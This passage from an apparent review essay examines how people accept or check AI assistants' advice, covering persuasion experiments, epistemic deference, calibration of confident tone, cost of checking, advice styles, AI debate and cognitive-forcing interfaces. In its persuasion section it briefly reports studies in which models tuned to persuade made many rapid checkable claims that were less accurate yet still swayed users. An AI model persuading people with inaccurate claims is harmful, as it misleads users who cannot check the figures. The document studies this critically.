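*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern for human persuaders. Across the human and AI groups in its experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive impact. An unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a constrained version. The number of claims could also help explain why people agreed more with the AI than with human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the AI wrote much longer messages.

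Information may also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, while Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. A conversation gives a model room for more facts. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments on immigration and schools, the main arguments were much the same in both formats, so the conversations may have added less new information.

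The number of facts can itself be a cue, like the twenty reasons in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement. So these findings don't necessarily show that people weigh the evidence when getting more of it changes their minds.

The pace of these conversations makes careful checking unlikely. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply facts. Conversations with persuasive models lasted nine minutes on average. At that length, a user would have received a new claim about every 22 seconds while also reading the rest of the text and writing replies. The user could notice that a claim seemed relevant and plausible, but would have had little time to look up many claims.

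The most troubling evidence is Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If users had been catching the false claims, the models should have lost some influence, but any loss was apparently too small to matter.

This does not prove that users merely counted facts, since someone can weigh an argument carefully while assuming its facts are true. If an assistant invents a figure for the cost of a policy, a user may think hard about whether the policy is worth that much and still be misled because she trusted the figure. Labels and other authority cues might matter most here, by making people willing to accept figures they cannot check, even if they judge for themselves what the figures imply.

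A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. This is also some evidence that the changes were more than a passing impression, since the elaboration likelihood model associates lasting change with the central route. But more than half of the effect had disappeared, and without a comparison group persuaded by simple cues, it is hard to say how much should have remained.

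The link between facts and persuasion is less certain than the study's size suggests. Across strategies, the average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers assigned strategies at random, but a model told to supply facts may also have written longer, more confident or better organized replies, and any of these differences could account for part of the persuasion.

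A better test would vary the number of facts separately from their relevance. In the invented ratings below, readers judge a proposal on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Facts in the message | Readers weigh the facts | Readers count the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant | 5 | 5 |
| 20 relevant | 8 | 8 |
| 5 relevant, 15 irrelevant | 5 | 8 |

The first two rows look the same whether readers count the facts or weigh them, so a correlation between the number of claims and persuasion cannot show which they are doing. Only the last row differs. If the experimenter also put an expert's title on half of the messages, the last row would show whether the title made people more likely to count the facts than to weigh them.

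## When is it reasonable to accept advice without checking it?

People who accept an assistant's figures without checking them may be acting sensibly. Hardly anyone has examined the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and it would be foolish to doubt it for that reason. Whether low scrutiny is reasonable depends on whether the user has good grounds for trusting the adviser and whether checking is worth the trouble.

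### The argument for relying on experts

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to think that somebody else has the evidence. For example, if a cancer specialist tells her that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer, she can rationally believe it without reading any studies.

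Hardwig thinks that a layperson who tries to learn enough to judge for herself would usually end up with worse beliefs, because a little reading does not make her judgment as good as the specialist's. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." Experts also accept claims they have not checked within their own fields. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that took well over a hundred person-years of work, and many of its authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

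He allows several exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert is biased or lying, and she has nobody to defer to if the experts disagree or she cannot tell who they are. Somebody at the end of the chain of trust must also have the evidence.

AI assistants may not meet that last condition, since a language model can produce a confident answer that no inquiry supports. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) avoids the problem by basing authority on reliability. If a system has a much better record than the user on some kind of question, she has a reason to believe its answers, however it arrives at them. Defenders of Zagzebski's strict account of authority would say the user should set her own reasons aside, because combining them with the system's answer would only make her less accurate.

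Lange rejects that view. He argues that users should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but reconsider in four situations: the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something that probably did not factor into the system's answer. The list is sensible, but users have to pay some attention to notice when any of these situations applies.

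### Trusting with one's eyes open

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) explain in *Epistemic Vigilance* how people might stay alert to bad advice without much effort. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also loosely monitor everyone's path and become more alert when somebody behaves oddly. In this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust in general.

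Some of this vigilance takes little effort beyond understanding what someone says. In one of their examples, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Understanding her remark brings to mind how long medical training takes, and you notice that something is wrong. But this check catches only errors that clash with a belief the listener already has. The traveller with the power bank knew nothing about battery fires, so the assistant's reason didn't clash with anything she believed.

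Sperber and colleagues also question the idea that people automatically believe what they hear. Daniel Gilbert's team had found that distracted people tended to remember false statements about the meaning of Hopi words as true. This effect disappeared when later experimenters used statements that would matter to a listener if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father". Many experiments on AI advice use trivia, so they may underestimate how alert people are when they care about the answer.

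Sperber and colleagues say that the value of vigilance against incompetence, rather than dishonesty, depends on how much effort it takes and how well it works. They consider deception the greater danger in human communication. With an AI assistant, errors that sound honest may be the more common problem, so the effort and reliability of checking are especially important.

### What a confident tone is worth as evidence

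Information about a source can be good evidence for accepting its advice. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, note that a patient does not have to review the literature before accepting a doctor's treatment. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, proposed a Bayesian model of appeals to experts that accounts for the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, and people's ratings in two experiments broadly matched the model.

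Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, applied a similar model to politicians' endorsements. It uses the same rule as the email study, written with probabilities instead of odds:

P(true | said) = P(true) × P(said | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(said | true) + P(false) × P(said | false)]

Here P(said | true) is the chance that the source would make the claim if it were true. Madsen asked 252 Americans for such estimates. On average, they thought a trustworthy expert would support a good policy 80 percent of the time and a bad one 23 percent of the time. If a voter thinks a policy is 50 percent likely to be good, that expert's support should raise her estimate to 78 percent (80 ÷ 103). For an untrustworthy expert, the averages were 35 and 60 percent, so support should lower her estimate to 37 percent. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* adds the direction and strength of a source's bias, which would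 matter when a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own goods.

The same rule applies to tone. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first sounds sure in 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, while the second always sounds sure.

| | First assistant, sounds sure | First assistant, sounds unsure | Second assistant, always sounds sure |
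|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Chance that an answer is right | 92% | 36% | 80% |

The first assistant's confident tone is three times as common with right answers as with wrong ones, so its confident answers have a 92 percent chance of being right, compared with 80 percent for its answers overall. The assistant is calibrated if users take "I'm sure" to mean about a 92 percent chance of being right and "I'm not sure" to mean about 36 percent. The second assistant's tone is equally common with right and wrong answers, so it should not affect how much users trust an answer. A user may still reasonably accept its answers, but only because of its record. If she interprets its confident tone as she would the first assistant's, she will overestimate its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

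### When checking pays

A simple rule for deciding whether to check is to compare the cost of checking with what it can be expected to save:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

The figures below are invented. Opening the airline's baggage page takes a dollar's worth of the traveller's time, and a wrong answer would cost her $200 in delay and trouble at the airport.

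| Question and check | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power bank, open the airline's page | 10% | 80% | $200 | $16.00 | $1.00 |
| Power bank, reread the answer | 10% | 2% | $200 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Film's running time, look it up | 10% | 80% | $1 | $0.08 | $1.00 |
| Power bank with a better assistant, open the airline's page | 0.5% | 80% | $200 | $0.80 | $1.00 |

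Rereading the advice carefully is of little use here because the traveller cannot recognize the error. Opening the page is well worth the effort until the assistant becomes very accurate. Even then, the $200 covers only her own inconvenience. A fire in the hold would be far worse, and other passengers would bear much of the loss.

The rule doesn't account for the fact that checking can make a user reject a right answer. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and a user thinks over each answer. She corrects half of its errors but also replaces one in ten of its right answers with a wrong one. Over 1,000 answers, she fixes 25 errors and creates 95, so her accuracy falls from 95 to 88 percent, even if the thinking takes no time or effort. If the assistant were right only 60 percent of the time, she would fix 200 errors and create 60. These examples illustrate Hardwig's argument.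 Scrutiny helps only if the user's judgment, or the source she consults, is good enough relative to the adviser.

Checking a piece of advice may take little effort, but the effort adds up when someone does it fifty times a day. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) distinguishes a single mental effort from the recurring burden of reconciling AI advice with one's own views. It proposes that people who consider themselves experts feel this burden partly because they must keep deciding whether to trust the system.

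### Do people weigh these costs?

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed an explanation for overreliance on AI systems in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. They tested this with mazes for which a simulated AI suggested an exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check.

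Later experiments with language models fit this account fairly well. In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations that gave people nothing to compare with the answer increased overreliance, while links reduced it. People with money at stake asked for AI advice slightly less often in two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Money and feedback together made participants in Shaw and Nave's study reject more wrong answers. But none of these experiments measured how much time and effort checking took each person, and almost any behavior looks rational if one can assume whatever amount would justify it.

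People can also weigh the effort of checking against its benefit sensibly but start from wrong estimates. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which reliance depends on how accurate people believe the system is, how accurate they believe they are, and what is at stake. An authority cue can distort their belief about the system's accuracy. If a confident tone convinces the traveller that the chance of error is 0.5 percent when it is 10 percent, she will skip a check worth sixteen times the effort. She would look careless to an observer, although her only mistake was to overestimate the assistant's accuracy.

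Whether it is reasonable to accept advice without checking it also depends on who bears the loss if the advice is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have been stricter with lawyers who filed citations fabricated by AI, treating these as failures of professional verification. It seems fair to expect more checking from people whose clients pay them to do it.

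### Is deference becoming more reasonable?

Accepting AI advice becomes more reasonable as the systems improve. Lange cites the *AI Index Report 2024*, which found that AI had surpassed human experts in tasks such as image classification and medical diagnosis but still struggled with competition mathematics. The finding about mathematics is now out of date, because the best AI systems outscore nearly all human contestants.

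An assistant can help people who would do badly alone even if it is not especially accurate. Judging by how well people did with and without the assistant in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, it would have helped overall if it was right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming they used it the same way whatever its accuracy. When people were offered money and given feedback, their unassisted performance was better, which raises the threshold to about 53 percent. Most assistants would easily pass either threshold on ordinary questions.

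Shaw and Nave treat the dangers of cognitive surrender as "a design and education challenge" rather than a reason for alarm, and they want to preserve the efficiency that AI offers. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise accept that following AI advice is usually rational.

People who use a system can make less accurate decisions than its test results suggest. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work through ten medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Accepting a model's advice without checking it cannot help a patient who left out an important symptom or misunderstood the reply.

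Users also can't tell from average accuracy which answers to doubt. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs by which people notice a failing human expert, such as hesitation. That overstates the case for assistants that hedge or show their reasoning, but right and wrong answers can still look much alike. Users may then have to rely on whether an answer surprises them. Collins and colleagues found that people considered a source less reliable after it made an unexpected claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Judging by surprise is reasonable when users' expectations are good, but on an unfamiliar subject it may lead them to distrust a correct answer and accept a plausible mistake.

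Greater accuracy may make an assistant's remaining errors harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. Participants missed about 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Reading advice is a different task, but someone who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred answers may well read the next one less carefully. If so, improving an assistant makes errors rarer and checking less worthwhile, but it also makes any error that does occur more likely to get through.

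Experience does not necessarily teach users when to check. Participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues learned little from an assistant's errors unless someone told them the right answers. After a hundred pleasant conversations, a user may therefore have no better reason to trust the assistant than she had at the start. Published tests can give her one, much as Hardwig's patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but only if the tests resemble her questions.

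The simple rule also leaves out that checking can help people maintain their own skills. Shaw and Nave cite research in which repeated reliance on AI weakened doctors' unaided performance at endoscopy. Ibrahim and colleagues are less worried about people getting slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They see more danger in losing the general ability to reason and evaluate information, because people need it to notice when an assistant is wrong. Some checks may therefore be worth doing as practice even when they wouldn't otherwise justify the effort, particularly for people whose job is to catch errors.

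Rather than encourage users to check every answer, designers would do better to direct scrutiny to the answers where it is worth the effort. Suppose that users of the two assistants in the earlier example have time to check 220 answers each. With the first assistant, they can check the 220 answers that sounded unsure, which include 140 of its 200 errors. With the second, they have to choose answers at random, and these will include only about 44 errors. The first assistant's users would do better still by skipping unsure answers that hardly matter and checking a few important confident ones instead.

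## Which ways of wording an answer make people think harder?

Besides hedging, an assistant can direct a user's attention by holding back its conclusion, presenting the other side or criticizing its own answer. The invented replies below are all to the traveller who wants to pack her power bank in her suitcase.

| Form | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Pack it in your suitcase, where it will be away from the passengers if it overheats. |
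| Question to the user | If the battery caught fire during the flight, who would need to reach it? |
| Steps without a conclusion | Power banks can catch fire. The crew can put out a small fire if they see it early. During the flight they can reach the cabin, but usually not the hold. |
| Two competing answers | Suitcase: a fire would start away from the passengers. Hand luggage: the crew would notice a fire and could put it out. |
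| Critique of its own answer | Pack it in your suitcase, away from the passengers. But this assumes that nobody would need to reach the battery in a fire. |

The last four give her a chance to see what is wrong with the first, but the assistant could write them only if it knew that being able to reach the battery matters. An assistant that believed the battery belonged in the hold might ask whether she wants a burning battery next to the passengers, and thinking about that question would lead her to the wrong conclusion.

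As with hedging, harder thinking should make people more discerning, not just more doubtful of right and wrong answers alike.

### Eight styles of advice

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. After answering, participants could ask for advice and then change their answer. They asked for advice about 77 percent of the time. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles, using evidence from Wikipedia.

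| Style | What the advice did | Gain in accuracy | Users' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Oracle") | Stated the decisive fact | Reliable | Middle |
| Scaffold | Gave reasons step by step | 22 points | Middle |
| Triggering distrust | Mixed absurdities into the facts | 18 points | Not high |
| Information distortion | Left out or altered a key detail | 13 points | Middle |
| Intentional misleading | Added a misleading question | Reliable | Near the bottom |
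| Alternative framing | Added distracting context | 10 points, not reliable | Top |
| Interpretive alternative | Raised competing readings | Not reliable | Near the bottom |
| Socratic questioning | Asked about missing information | None | Middle |

Overall accuracy rose from 56.1 to 72.3 percent. The scaffold and the direct style did best, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first.

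The direct style differed from the confident verdicts that assistants usually give. For the claim that *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, the decisive fact was that its characters live in Manhattan. The direct advice was always accurate, so nobody could rely on it too much. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a scaffold would help people notice when an assistant is wrong.

Even misleading advice helped somewhat. Sabouri and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who notice an unreliable adviser examine the claim more closely. A simpler explanation is that much of this advice still contained the evidence. One absurd reply described the noble gases as generous members of high society, but also correctly called them odorless and slow to react. One participant, faced with competing interpretations, stopped reading the confusing questions and relied on the facts that came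 before them. By contrast, the Socratic advice for the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected, which is little help to someone who doesn't know Knight co-founded Nike.

The experiment's main weakness is that each style had its own five claims, the same for every participant, so nobody can separate the effect of the style from that of the claims. Suppose the benefit of advice varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over five claims is then uncertain by about 9 points (20 ÷ √5), and the difference between two styles by about 13. The statistical tests accounted for differences between participants but not between claims, so they overstate the certainty of the ranking of the styles.

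Another problem is that 26 of the 40 claims were false. Someone who called every claim false would have scored 65 percent, 9 points better than participants did before they saw any advice. If four of a style's five claims were false, that person would have scored 80 percent for that style. As Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge, a style could therefore raise accuracy just by making people more skeptical.

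The extra thinking added about 12 seconds per claim with the scaffold and about 18 seconds with Socratic questions, compared with the direct style. People became more confident after every style of advice, including those that did not reliably improve their answers. They liked alternative framing best, and one participant called it quick and uncomplicated. A company that chose its wording by user ratings might therefore have passed over the two styles that helped most.

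### When questions help

In an earlier experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People recognized flawed statements more often when an AI system turned the relevant information into a question than when it explained its judgment or gave no help. Questions helped more than explanations even though the system giving the explanations was always correct.

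MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that questions from an AI system helped people judge flawed statements and made them want more information before making up their minds. Both effects could reflect either closer scrutiny or general suspicion, because the paper reports the gain in judgment only for flawed statements.

The difference in tasks may explain why questions helped here but not in the study by Sabouri and colleagues. A reader can find a gap in an argument by thinking it through, but she can't work out who founded ASICS that way. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, a question can give a reader the motivation to think harder, but it gives her the ability only if it points to something she already knows or can see.

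Experts may find questions meant to prompt reflection obvious. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a system that predicted how well treatments for back pain would work. The system accompanied its predictions with questions, such as whether it mattered that the patient, at 47, was close to a warning threshold of 50. The specialists said such questions would do little for their usual reasoning, because they already considered these factors or thought them unimportant. But they could imagine the questions being useful as reminders at the end of a tiring day, or as a way to stop novices from simply following the prediction.

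The specialists wanted questions about things they might otherwise overlook, and questions they could answer and act on. Such questions are hard to generate automatically. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write them, a few mentioned details, such as hemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A question can mislead people much as a false statement can, by implying that something matters or that someone has measured it.

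### Answers that criticize themselves

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested "provocations", which are criticisms of an AI system's suggestions. In sessions of up to 90 minutes, 24 people used a spreadsheet tool to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options. For half the participants, each suggestion came with a provocation of up to two sentences about its risks, limits or biases.

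In interviews and while thinking aloud, people showed signs that the criticisms had made them reconsider the criteria. But the criticisms had no significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often people voiced reflections, or their overall scores for reflection and trust. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

However, people who saw criticisms agreed less that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong (3.08 versus 4.08 on a five-point scale, p = .039). They also gave the system higher ratings for providing security. Drosos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance on the criticisms. Users may assume that a system that points out some of its faults has looked for all of them, which would make self-criticism an authority cue. The questionnaires had more than 30 items, though, so one or two differences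 of this kind could easily arise by chance.

The experiment cannot show whether people became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, because a shortlist of films has no correct answer. A better test would use a task with known answers, attach criticisms to both good and bad suggestions, and measure whether people rejected more of the bad ones.

### Explaining why this and not that

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary explanations make people more likely to follow an answer, whether it is right or wrong. One reason may be that these explanations support the assistant's answer without mentioning the one the user had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by explaining why one choice is better than the one the user would probably have made. For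 someone who wants to lose weight, the explanation might be that running is better than Pilates because running is a cardio exercise.

In one experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with a simulated AI, then five more alone. The control group answered all 24 without the AI. The researchers trained a model on other people's answers to predict which exercise a person would probably choose.

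| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrast with the likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the AI's help | – | 58% | 56% |
| Correct alone afterward | 32% | 39% | 47% |

People learned more when the AI contrasted its choice with the answer it expected them to give than when it gave an ordinary explanation (p = .02), and they were not reliably less accurate while they had the AI. The gain was 8 points, or less than half a question out of five. People scored 47 percent afterward with this contrast and 41 percent when the AI compared its choice with a random alternative. That difference was not quite significant (p = .09), so it is only weak evidence that anticipating the user's own answer matters.

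Learning the task is different from catching the AI's errors. Across all the AI designs, people answered 14 percent of the questions correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while people without AI answered 29 percent of the same questions correctly. The contrast did little to help users avoid these errors because the system compared its wrong exercise with another wrong one, so thinking hard about which was better could only lead to a wrong answer.

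### Two assistants on opposite sides

A debate guarantees that somebody argues for the right answer, at least when there are only two possible answers. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* on 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptics.

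Participants judged claims about the disease before and after three rounds of conversation. They talked either to two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or to one copy that argued for a single side, which was the correct side about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report separate results for single advisers who agreed with the participant and those who disagreed, and the rows for a right or wrong single adviser combine these results.

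| Source of advice | Correct before | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

People with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15 percent of both, so the debate had not simply made them more stubborn or more doubtful. Among skeptics, the results of the two formats did not differ reliably.

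People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying they were 50 percent confident.

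But the comparison favors debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time, and few people would choose such an assistant. The table implies that a single adviser would do as well as a debate if it were right about 70 percent of the time, assuming people responded to it in the same way. If it were right more often, a debate would make users less accurate on average, because it gives the wrong side an advocate even when the assistant would have answered correctly. Debates are also slow, at about 11 minutes per session in this experiment. They make more sense for important questions on which the assistant is unsure than as a standard way to answer.

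Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Across their experiments, 507 participants each judged one claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after participants read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (p = .028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

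Part of the improvement may come from the low starting point. When there are two possible answers, a group that begins at 41 percent will move toward 50 if some of its members guess again. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was reliable. Across the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

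### After the aid is gone

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to a related question. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might then judge a claim about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure is 49 to 67 percent, so people may have been guessing.

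The contrastive explanations improved people's unaided answers within a single session. Longer studies of other designs are less encouraging. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani and colleagues had people discuss news stories with a persuasive AI over a month. People were more accurate while they had the AI, but four weeks later, the 67 who finished were less accurate without it than they had been at the start. The researchers suggested that Socratic questions might do more to build skills.

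In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot of that kind with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants had to spot genuine photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio captioned with a claim about voter registration in Pennsylvania in 2024. The chatbot asked about the picture, the source and the evidence in five steps before it gave a verdict. Other participants got links, a written explanation or no help.

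Immediately afterward, people who had used the chatbot were slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.097, p = .023). If scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot user would outscore a random control participant about 53 percent of the time. This measure counts true claims as well as false ones, so the improvement wasn't just greater suspicion. All three kinds of help also made people less willing to share false claims.

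A week later, without any help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. It had declined relative to the control group, most sharply in India and Singapore. Some decline is unsurprising, because the group that gained most also had the most to lose. But in India the decline was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed, and forgetting particular corrections cannot explain that.

Jaidka and colleagues think people learned to trust the chatbot's verdict without practicing its method. They cite another experiment, with 894 people, in which those who got political information from a chatbot felt better informed than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at spotting misinformation. The five-step chatbot may have had a similar problem because it always gave a verdict, so users could answer its questions carelessly and still learn whether the caption was false.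 A version that withheld the verdict until users had reached their own might teach them more, but they would also have more reason to stop using it.

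## Which interface designs make people check?

An interface can use cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before or while they take advice. A travel app might ask a traveller where she would pack her power bank and show the assistant's advice only after she has chosen. Other designs show the answer immediately but add a warning or mark doubtful words in color.

### Answer first, wait or ask

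Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace cognitive forcing to fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" keeps people from acting on a first impression. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the three designs they tested, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it if they wanted it.

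Users who answer before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A delay before the AI's answer appears gives users time to think, and having to request it makes them consider whether they need help.

With these steps, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than when each suggestion came with only an explanation. But they also followed fewer of its correct suggestions, as Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

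As with hedging, the drop in overreliance may therefore reflect general doubt. If a forcing step made people reject a random quarter of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, overreliance would fall by a quarter even though nobody had checked any of them.

The steps helped people with a high need for cognition most, but people who avoid effortful thinking probably need the help more. An interface can make them wait, but they may not spend the time thinking about the advice. If it asks for their own answer, they can enter anything to reach the next screen.

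People also gave the lowest ratings to the steps that reduced overreliance most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

Later tests have been less favorable. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373). Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Extra thought may not reveal which recommendations are wrong when the judgment is this difficult, but the link with need for cognition suggests that motivation also mattered.

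*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, 2026) covers a task in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. Delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues had noticed the same trade-off.

### Leaving part of the work to the user

An interface can also give people an incomplete explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

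Partial explanations made people follow fewer wrong suggestions than no explanation did, though the results varied with people's need for cognition and the difficulty of the task. *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. A complete solution may make checking easier in a task like finding a route, because people can add up the length of the whole route and compare it with another. A partial explanation leaves them more to work out. Leaving something out seems more useful when the complete explanation would persuade people without giving them anything to check.

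Alternatively, the user can do the reasoning and the AI can criticize it. In an experiment by Harry Yizhou Tian, Hasan Amin and Ming Yin, this approach reduced overreliance but required more mental effort, according to CHI 2026 map, an online guide to papers from a human-computer interaction conference.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan before carrying out a longer task. Users can check the plan for mistakes, but a plausible plan may reassure them as a plausible answer does. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing steps help, using five writing tasks such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Their 214 participants saw an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

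Before giving their final judgment, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who identified assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most (p = .008). Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so these results do not show that either forcing step was better than none.

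The result is harder to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted and unadjusted analyses conflict. In the unadjusted figures, the group that identified assumptions was the most accurate. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, however, they report that identifying assumptions more than halved the odds of an accurate judgment relative to the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). The adjustment reverses the order of all four groups. People also judged more accurately when a plan contained an error in the adjusted analysis, but less accurately in the unadjusted figures.

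The simplest explanation is that the analysis predicted inaccurate judgments, but Ghosh and colleagues read it as predicting accurate ones. If so, identifying assumptions helped people more than clicking "Proceed", and the experiment is better evidence for cognitive forcing than its main comparison suggests. If not, identifying assumptions may have done harm.

Asking about assumptions may work better than asking what-if questions because a reader can compare an assumption with the task in front of her, whereas a question about a step that fails requires her to imagine the consequences. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. When asked about assumptions, this person noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

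Participants in the main experiment found identifying assumptions less mentally demanding than doing both exercises. They rated doing both as the most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce the number of errors they missed. As in Buçinca's experiment, participants' ratings poorly predicted what worked.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

Designs that demand less of the user could avoid some of these drawbacks. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such designs in a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers showed good and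 bad advice about equally often.

One group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model was uncertain about. A fourth saw advice that didn't state the answer and instead either argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

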